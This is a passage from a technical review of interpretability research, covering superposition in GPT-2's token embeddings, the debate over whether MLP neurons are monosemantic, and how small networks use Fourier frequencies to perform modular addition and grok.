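to the score of token j whenever token i is the current one. There are 16.8 million of these direct weights, one for each pair of tokens, but the two matrices contain only 2.1 million numbers. So training can't set each weight separately. A change to eᵢ that raises the score of one token also alters the scores of all the tokens whose output vectors overlap with that token's.

The researchers' main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Nothing in training would favor such a weight if each weight could be set independently.

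Turner and colleagues measured two things about each weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities change without it. For a direct weight this is

½ wᵢⱼ² × average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j, and positions where token i is not the current token count as zero in the average. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it. If the next token is something other than j, removing the weight changes the loss by

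log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−w)))

For a positive w this is always negative, so removing a positive weight from "IN" to "utions" always lowers the loss. The reduction is small if pⱼ is small. With w = 2 and a probability of one in 10,000, it would be less than 0.0001 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural).

The attention layer and the MLP lower the score of "utions" enough that it is never a likely continuation, and its weight from "IN" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones. When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top and plausible upper-case continuations replaced it, with "T" first and "E" second.

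They then extended the method to the whole model. They kept the attention heads and replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the MLP's output from its input. This gave 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores. The original model's loss was 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly would give 8.32. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss far more.

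In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. The total harm from the harmful weights was only about 8% of the total help from the others. The weights that affected the output most were overwhelmingly helpful, presumably because training corrects such weights more strongly.

Token vectors in a trained language model do interfere with each other, but most of this interference has little effect on the predictions. The amount may differ in larger models, because the typical overlap must be at least 0.06 for 4,096 vectors in 256 dimensions, but only 0.036 for GPT-2 small. The loss was also still falling when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

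### The dispute over neurons

In late 2026 several researchers questioned whether superposition is as common as the field had assumed. Most of the argument is about MLP neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model, and superposition was the leading explanation.

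In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong. He retrained the image model InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He warns that the exact share depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity one examines.

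*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model needs few of its neurons at any moment. In a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, switching off the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. These counts don't show whether each neuron has one job.

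Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

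These findings are about neurons, and an embedding table has none. Its columns can't stand in for neurons, because rotating the vector space changes all of them. Also, in GPT-2 small, most of the vectors added to the residual stream would have to overlap even if every neuron had exactly one job. The model has 36,864 neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the stream, and the stream has only 768 dimensions for these vectors and the embeddings of 50,257 tokens.

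Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes this combined position. She expects "something like superposition-type compression" in the residual stream of a model that is using its full capacity, but not in its neurons. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, with errors that would probably not be worth correcting. Of the views in this dispute, hers bears most directly on token embeddings, because a token's embedding is the starting value of the residual stream.

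The result for "IN" and "utions" doesn't depend on who is right about neurons, because the weight between them is the dot product of two token vectors. Turner and colleagues computed it without using neurons, a transcoder or any other learned list of features.

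## How does a small transformer use Fourier frequencies to add?

Researchers can trace how a network trained only on arithmetic gets from its embeddings to its answer. Nanda and colleagues first did this with a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. The network has one layer, with four attention heads (units that each bring in information from other tokens) and an MLP of 512 neurons. It computes scores for the 113 possible answers from the final vector at the equals sign. The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs).

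The network soon answered every training pair correctly but still did poorly on the other 70%. Its accuracy on those unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes it in multiplication too. The same network, trained with the same settings, memorised its training pairs by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

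### Five circles and a rule for adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained number embeddings had non-negligible power at only six of the 56 frequencies. The later parts of the network made significant use of just five, which are its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

At a key frequency k, the embedding of the number n contains cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding 1 to n moves the point k/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. Because adding 113 moves the point through k full turns, a sum and its remainder after division by 113 correspond to the same point.

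The network's method, which the researchers call Fourier multiplication, has three steps:

1. The embedding table supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for each key frequency.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c:
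   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The final score of c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five key frequencies w. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, so the terms add up there and mostly cancel for other values of c.

The third step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer, so the weights can store them. The second step is harder because it multiplies a function of a by a function of b, and a matrix can't multiply two inputs together.

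### Ten plus five on a clock

The twelve-hour clock is small enough to work through by hand. At frequency 1, the number 10 sits at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 5 sits at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The two identities give

cosine: 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0
sine: (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, the position of 3 on the clock. This is the correct answer, since 10 + 5 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. The table shows the scores of all twelve answers at this frequency and what happens when the network adds a second circle with frequency 5.

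| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one circle, the correct answer, 3, already scores highest, but only by 0.13. With both circles, it leads by 1, because the answers next to 3 on the first circle are far from it on the second.

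With 113 numbers, a single circle is much more crowded. At any frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. If the five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are 16 too high or too low, score 2.6.

### Evidence from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues looked for the result of each step, because a sparse spectrum alone would not show that the network adds in this way. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores was almost entirely a combination of ten waves over the possible answers, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's magnitude. Each wave has a matching direction in the space of neuron activations. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations.

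For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using products of waves at one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
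| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. The differences between the other losses matter little in practice because all of them are close to zero, but they do show that nothing outside the key frequencies was helping. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

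### What happens before the network generalises

Nanda and colleagues used the finished network's key frequencies to measure how much earlier versions of the network relied on them. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the scores, so this loss falls as the Fourier method improves. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and used the training pairs. This loss rises when the network stops depending on memorised answers.

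Training had three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised, and the key frequencies played no part. From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was replacing memorisation with a method based on the key frequencies, although the ordinary losses on training and test pairs hardly moved. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and the test loss finally dropped. The embedding table also became much sparser in this last phase, so its nearly empty spectrum emerged late in training.

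Weight decay seems to drive the change because the Fourier method solves the task with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks didn't grok. Given enough training pairs, they generalised without the delay.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely for grokking. It also notes that researchers usually derive the measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier points in training. Someone watching the original run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five frequencies to look at.

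Networks may learn a rough version of the method before they generalise. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied MLPs without attention, including some trained with so many wrong labels that they never generalised and had an accuracy of 0.40%. The timing of the waves in their weights was still largely correct, and clean networks rebuilt from that timing alone reached 95.8%. In these networks, grokking would then be the sharpening of the rough method.

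### The clock and the pizza

Attention can do the multiplication that the second step needs. A head takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and because the weights depend on the tokens, it can multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. To test what happens without this ability, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed at a constant, so that attention could only add the two embeddings.

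Both kinds put the numbers on circles. They call the method of Nanda and colleagues the clock, and for one frequency its score is

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

The networks with constant attention appeared to use another method, called the pizza. It takes the midpoint of the two embeddings, which lies inside the circle. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 5 is (−0.18, −0.18), at an angle of 225 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, the position of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 2, whose sum is also 3, lies at 45 degrees, and doubling that gives 90 degrees again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

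The MLP can double an angle using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For the midpoint of 10 and 5, |x| − |y| is 0, and the same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.26. Together these values give the vector (0, 0.26), which points towards 3.

It is a short vector, however. Midpoints are closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle, and the score carries this as an extra factor:

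pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

For 1 + 2 the factor is 0.97, and for 10 + 5 it is 0.26. When two numbers are exactly opposite each other, the factor is zero and the method fails. For example, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. One pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues reduced its embeddings to a single circle, and 91.4% when they kept the first six principal components, or three circles.

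The extra factor also helps test which formula a network follows. When the researchers isolated the circles one at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. A second test compares how a score changes with small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The two responses had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one. When the researchers blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions, the networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other.

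Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings by a strict test, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The test requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure sine wave. Other transformers arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Some of these embeddings may still be made of a few sine waves, since a principal component that mixes two frequencies fails the test.

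### How the MLP doubles an angle

The formula with absolute values shows that an MLP could double an angle, but trained networks use many neurons with less tidy weights. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains what these neurons do together in constant-attention networks.

Each neuron mostly works at one frequency and has its own preferred direction. It responds most when the midpoint of the two embeddings lies in that direction, and its output raises the scores of answers at twice the angle. A neuron that prefers 225 degrees, for example, raises answers near 90 degrees. The preferred directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons comes close to an integral over all directions φ, from −π to π:

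∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The MLP in effect estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. In the main network, the estimate was off by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also used the weights to prove an upper bound on the error without running the network on every input, but the bound is 48% to 70%, so part of the neurons' accuracy remains unexplained. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron's main frequency was the same at its input and output, and the error was usually below 10%.

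Their most surprising result concerns the scores. These networks had constant attention and should have been pizzas, yet in the main one the clock formula fitted the complete scores better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. (R² is the share of variance explained.) The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly at double their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

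This term boosts the correct answer most when a and b are opposite each other on the circle, which is where the pizza algorithm fails. The total score then depends much less on the distance between a and b, and resembles the score from the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had already seen circles at double the frequency in their embeddings. They gave the same formula for the contribution of these "accompanying pizzas", but judged that it mattered little to the final predictions. A peak at frequency 2k in a power spectrum may therefore be there to correct the errors of frequency k.

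### Are they still two algorithms?

If a network without working attention can produce clock-like scores, we can't tell from the scores which method a network used. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compared the neurons instead. In clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs, the input to a typical first-layer neuron was best described as a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. The products of waves that Nanda and colleagues had fitted to their neurons were needed only in later layers.

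They describe all these networks as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. For instance, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way. But each frequency can still narrow the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in the group at every frequency.

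A study from December 2025 makes the sharper claim that the pure clock does not occur in practice. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from neurons whose input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase, as one might expect since a + b = b + a, then all the neurons at one frequency depend on just two numbers:

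(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb))

This sum is twice the pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs it fills a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on the positions of a and b separately, and the pairs of positions form a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The inputs to the neurons don't form the clock's circle of summed angles in either case.

The researchers then tested which shape appears in one clock and one pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance in the inputs to the neurons at one frequency, and the plots showed the disc. The researchers also trained 703 networks of each type. With either kind of attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together, as the disc predicts. Only MLPs that received the two embeddings concatenated rather than added formed the torus.

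The two kinds of transformer still differ. With ordinary attention, some neurons contain a wave in a + b, so attention performs a little of the clock's multiplication. The test that compares responses to a and b still separates the two kinds on average, though not for every network. All these experiments used addition modulo 59 and trained on 90% of the pairs. The original network used a modulus of 113 and trained on 30% of the pairs, and Nanda and colleagues found two attention heads in it that computed products of waves. Its attention may have done more of the multiplication.

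The clock and the pizza are different formulas, but the evidence no longer supports treating them as separate algorithms, one or the other of which a trained transformer learns. Both kinds of network mostly add the embeddings, double the angle in the MLP and compare the result with every answer. They differ in how much attention contributes. The dispute barely affects the embedding table, which has circles at a few frequencies either way.

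### The same circles without a transformer

Recurrent networks read tokens one at a time and update a single state vector after each, without attention. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one with a 256-dimensional state on addition modulo 113, again with 30% of the pairs. Its embeddings, states and output weights all had most of their power at the same six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Keeping only 12 dimensions of the embedding matrix, two for each frequency, was enough for perfect accuracy. Other runs used six to eight frequencies, always with two dimensions for each.

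Removing any one frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. When Rangamani removed them one after another, accuracy stayed at 100% after two, then fell to 87.3%, 28.3%, 6.2% and 0.885% (one in 113). This is consistent with the large effect of removing single frequencies from the transformer, because Nanda and colleagues measured that effect on loss. Removing one frequency narrows the right answer's lead over the others, which raises the loss, but the right answer can still come first.

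In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network that received the numbers as images also grokked, and it combined periodic features with the same trigonometric identities. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) gives a construction for a recurrent network that adds up a long sequence one element at a time. The trained networks in that study learned their waves one after another, which the paper counts as partial evidence that ordinary training can find such a solution.

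## Why does training on modular addition settle on a few frequencies?

Networks trained on modular addition repeatedly learn to add on circles, but the frequencies of those circles vary between networks. For example, the transformer of Nanda and colleagues and Rangamani's recurrent network both added modulo 113 but had no key frequency in common. A full explanation has to cover why the embeddings consist of waves, why there are so few frequencies, and what determines which ones a network learns.

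### Why waves suit addition

Adding 1 to every number, with 112 going back to 0, shifts every column of the embedding table by one place. This shift only rotates each cosine and sine pair by a fixed angle, which is why a network can add numbers by adding angles. Most other patterns change much more. For example, a column with a single 1 at number 7 becomes a column with a single 1 at number 8, which is at right angles to the original. Apart from a constant column, the cosine and sine pairs are the smallest sets of patterns that a shift turns into combinations of themselves, whereas a set of columns with a single 1 would need all 113 dimensions.

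In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) turned this link between shifts and waves into a theorem about networks. They consider a network whose output stays the same when its input list shifts. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so shifting the weights must also leave the network's behaviour unchanged. They assume that two sets of weights of equal size can behave identically only if each neuron's weights differ by a change of phase. Shifting the weights can therefore only change their phases, and only waves have this property.

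The proof also works for other finite groups (sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a polygon), with a more general kind of wave. However, it assumes complex-valued weights and a network that already has the symmetry. A modular addition network doesn't have this symmetry, because adding 1 to *a* also adds 1 to the correct answer. If the weights of different neurons are at right angles and of suitable length, the theorem implies that the weights contain every frequency rather than only a few.

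The choice of frequencies has to come from the random starting weights or the random selection of training pairs, because the full addition table gives no reason to prefer one nonzero frequency to another. If we multiply every number by 5 and keep the remainder after division by 113, then a + b = c becomes 5a + 5b = 5c, so the task is unchanged. But a wave of frequency 1 becomes a wave of frequency 5. Because 113 is prime, we can turn any nonzero frequency into any other by choosing a different multiplier.

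### How many circles are enough?

With a single circle, the right answer's score exceeds the next highest by 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. To give the right answer even half of the probability after the softmax, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 500, which takes large weights that weight decay penalises. With the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues, the gap is 2.4, and multiplying each cosine by 2 is enough.

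McCracken and colleagues give a general argument for why so few frequencies work. A randomly chosen frequency is equally likely to place a given wrong answer at any of the 112 positions on the circle not occupied by the right answer. The wrong answer is easily confused with the right one only if the two are close on almost every circle, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of circles. Since there are only p − 1 wrong answers to rule out (112 here), the number of circles needs to grow only as fast as the logarithm of p.

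Suppose there are m random frequencies with equal weight. According to their theorem, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.156 and ρ = ½, this simplifies to m > ln p. Since ln 113 is 4.7, five random frequencies should have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.78.

The logarithmic growth is more certain than the constants. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates the lead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, avoids this step and still gives logarithmic growth, but it requires 14 frequencies for the same guarantee. Trained networks also don't draw their frequencies independently or weight them equally.

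McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and MLPs on moduli that ranged over several orders of magnitude, and the number of frequencies learned closely followed a logarithmic curve. They also measured the margin, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, averaged over all pairs. It was 2.82 in networks that had learned a single frequency, and it rose roughly logarithmically with the number of frequencies. Single-frequency networks were rare and appeared only with unusual training settings.

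A logarithmic number of frequencies is therefore enough for a clear lead. But more frequencies would give a larger lead, so this argument alone doesn't explain why a network with room for 56 circles learns only five.

### The largest margin uses every frequency

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which network has the largest margin for a given total size of its weights. The margin is the right answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer, across all input pairs. This is relevant to training because an earlier theorem showed that, as the penalty on large weights approaches zero, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest possible margin for their size.

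Their network has one hidden layer and no embedding table. A neuron has a weight u(a) for each value of the first number, v(b) for each value of the second and w(c) for each answer, and it adds (u(a) + v(b))² w(c) to the score of c. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, the lead that one neuron contributes is

2/((p − 1)p²) × Σₖ û(k) v̂(k) ŵ(−k)

where û(k) gives the strength and phase of frequency k in u, and the sum leaves out k = 0. Only the product of u(a) and v(b) matters here, because the other parts of the square don't depend on both numbers.

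This formula explains why each neuron ends up with one frequency. Each term multiplies three strengths, while the limit on the weights applies to the sum of their squares. If a neuron splits its weights evenly between two frequencies, every strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product falls by a factor of 2√2. The two products add up to only 71% of what a single frequency would give.

A large average lead isn't enough, however, because the margin depends on the strongest wrong answer. When all 56 frequencies have equal weight, every wrong answer has the same score:

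Σₖ cos(2πkd/113) = −½ for every error d from 1 to 112

where k runs from 1 to 56. The right answer scores 56, so its lead is 56.5, or 1.01 per frequency. The five key frequencies give 0.48 per frequency. Morwani and colleagues prove that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113, then every network with the largest margin has one frequency per neuron and uses all the frequencies.

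Networks trained on addition modulo 71 matched the theorem. With squared units and the penalty the theorem assumes, each neuron had almost all of its power at one frequency, and every frequency appeared. With ReLU units and an ordinary penalty, the share of power at a neuron's main frequency was mostly around 90%.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the proof to sums of k numbers, using units that raise their input to the power k. This requires 2^(2k−2) × (p − 1) neurons, so each additional number in the sum quadruples the width. For four numbers and p = 47, the required width is 2,944 neurons. A trained network of that width used all 23 frequencies, with roughly the same number of neurons for each.

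The benefit of extra frequencies is also visible in the loss. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, built networks of 128 neurons for p = 23, keeping the size of the weights fixed and varying only the number of frequencies:

| Number of frequencies | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 (all) | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

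### Why transformers use fewer

Lack of space doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies. It has 512 neurons, more than the 448 in the theorem, and 56 circles, one for each frequency, would fit at right angles to one another in 112 of its 128 embedding dimensions.

The number of frequencies depends on the architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer learn about p/2 frequencies when each number is given as a one-hot input (a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere). When they added a trainable embedding table or another hidden layer, the network learned only a handful, which they say they can't explain.

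Weight decay may be part of the reason. Multiplying all the weights that carry one frequency by λ multiplies their ordinary weight decay penalty by λ². In a ReLU network with one-hot inputs, the output is a product of two layers of weights, so it also grows as λ², and the penalty for a given total output is the same however many frequencies share it. With an embedding table, the product has three layers and the output grows as λ³, so concentrating the weights in fewer frequencies gives the same output for a smaller penalty. The table below compares the right answer's lead for the same total penalty, in arbitrary units, when the frequencies share that penalty equally.

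| Frequencies | One-hot inputs | With an embedding table |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| The five key frequencies | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| All 56 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Using all 56 frequencies is about twice as good as using five when the model has no embedding table, but using five is better when it has one. This rough calculation treats each frequency as a clean cosine, and it shows only what weight decay favours, which may not be what gradient descent finds. The result matches the change that McCracken and colleagues observed.

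Morwani and colleagues' theorem avoids this effect through its choice of norm. The outputs of their squared units grow as λ³, and so does the norm, which sums the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths. The theorem also assumes that the network trains on every pair and that the penalty is close to zero. Nanda and colleagues' transformer meets none of these conditions, so its behavior doesn't contradict the theorem.

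### How one frequency takes over a neuron

The margin results describe the end of training. He et al. studied how a network reaches that point. Their main network has 512 ReLU neurons and one-hot inputs, and they train it on all pairs of numbers modulo 23.

A neuron's starting weights are random, so they contain a little of every frequency. For each frequency, let α be its strength in the neuron's input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment between the two phases. It is zero when the output phase is twice the input phase, the angle doubling that turns a midpoint into a sum. For squared units and small weights, He and colleagues derive

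dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D
dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D
dD/dt ≈ −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

where t is training time. Each frequency in each neuron has its own three equations, with no terms from other frequencies or neurons. A frequency grows faster if it is well aligned, and also if it is already strong, so small early advantages become large ones.

For example, suppose two perfectly aligned frequencies both have α = √2 β, a ratio that stays constant as they grow, and one starts 10% stronger than the other. In the equations, the stronger one becomes infinite in a finite time, when the weaker one is only 11 times its starting size. The small-weight approximation fails before then, but by the time it does, the stronger frequency dominates the neuron.

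He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, since each frequency's starting strength and alignment determine whether it wins. They prove that if all the frequencies start equally strong, the best-aligned one wins with high probability. Their account also fits the margin theory, because while all the scores are close to zero, reducing the loss is nearly the same as increasing the average lead, the quantity that favours one frequency per neuron.

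Both the theorem and the equations use squared units, but the trained networks used ReLU. One test of whether this matters replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x² or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³. So the solution needs only the symmetric part of the ReLU, and the square is also symmetric. Training with squared units worked less well, however, because a few neurons grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output.

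ReLU neurons are also slightly less concentrated on a single frequency. Even when a neuron started with only frequency k, small amounts of 3k and 5k appeared in its input weights during training. In the theory, the push toward the r-th multiple of k is about 1/r² as strong as the push toward k. A weak peak at three times a key frequency may therefore be a by-product of the ReLU.

In wide networks, the neurons together produce a sharp peak at the right answer and two false peaks half as high. For a = 10 and b = 5, with p = 23, the right answer is 15 and the false peaks are at 2a = 20 and 2b = 10. The false peaks arise because the network uses the same input weights for both numbers. The networks of Morwani and colleagues have separate weights for the two numbers, so they can cancel these peaks, but a transformer with a single embedding table starts with the same vector for a number in either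 position.

The lottery explains why a neuron has one frequency, but not why a whole network has only a few. The 512 neurons in the p = 23 network covered all 11 frequencies, as expected from many independent draws. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues also has 512 neurons, but it relied on only five of 56 frequencies. If each neuron had drawn its frequency at random, the chance of even one frequency being missing would have been below 1%.

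The shared embedding table probably accounts for much of this difference. With one-hot inputs, each neuron has its own input weights, but in a transformer all the neurons read from the same table, so a frequency that becomes stronger there becomes stronger at every neuron's input. Frequencies could then compete once across the whole network instead of separately in each of hundreds of neurons. The equations of He and colleagues don't include a shared table.

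They also trained on only 75% of the pairs, with weight decay, to study grokking. Frequencies were already competing while the network was memorising, but the missing pairs left noise at the losing frequencies. Weight decay later removed this noise, and the test loss fell. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the embedding table became sparse late in training.

### Multiplication without inverses

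Fourier structure also appears in tasks where the usual symmetry only partly holds. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. Multiplying by 3 can't be undone in this arithmetic, because different numbers can give the same result when multiplied by 3. The numbers therefore don't form a group under multiplication, and no single set of waves covers them all.

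The numbers modulo 165 split into eight classes, according to the largest factor each shares with 165, and each class is a group under multiplication. Modulo 15, for example, the numbers whose largest shared factor with 15 is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any of these by 6 leaves it unchanged, just as multiplying by 1 would. For instance, 6 × 12 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 12. In the order 6, 3, 9, 12, multiplying by 3 moves each number one place along and takes 12 back to 6. Multiplication within the class is therefore a shift along this list, so waves are useful again.

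Chen and colleagues put the numbers in each class into such an order and computed the Fourier spectrum of their embeddings. In the largest class, of 80 numbers, 8 of the 79 frequencies accounted for 97.0% of the variance. An even spread would have given those eight about 10%. The evidence is weaker in small classes. In one class of eight numbers, reaching 99.1% required four of the seven frequencies.

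Chen and colleagues then tried to predict the network's scores from those frequencies alone. For products within the largest class, the prediction explained 71.2% of the variance. The best result was 99.4%, but for a class of only two numbers. They describe their evidence as only correlational, since they haven't yet removed the frequencies to see whether the network fails. They also studied only moduli that aren't divisible by a square such as 4 or 9, because with other moduli some of the classes aren't groups.

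### What embeddings learn first from small weights

Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, studied the order in which structure appears in the embedding table when training starts with weights smaller than the usual scale of about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to a layer. In an addition task, the number embeddings first formed a smooth line in numerical order. Later the embeddings also separated into odd and even numbers, an alternating pattern with a period of 2.

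They trace this sequence to statistics of the training data. The simplest statistic is how often each answer occurs when a given token is in the input. More complex statistics also depend on the other tokens. In the equations for how the embeddings change, the terms for complex statistics multiply more embedding values together, so these terms are tiny when all the embeddings are small. The embeddings therefore reflect the simplest statistic first and the more complex ones later, as the weights grow.

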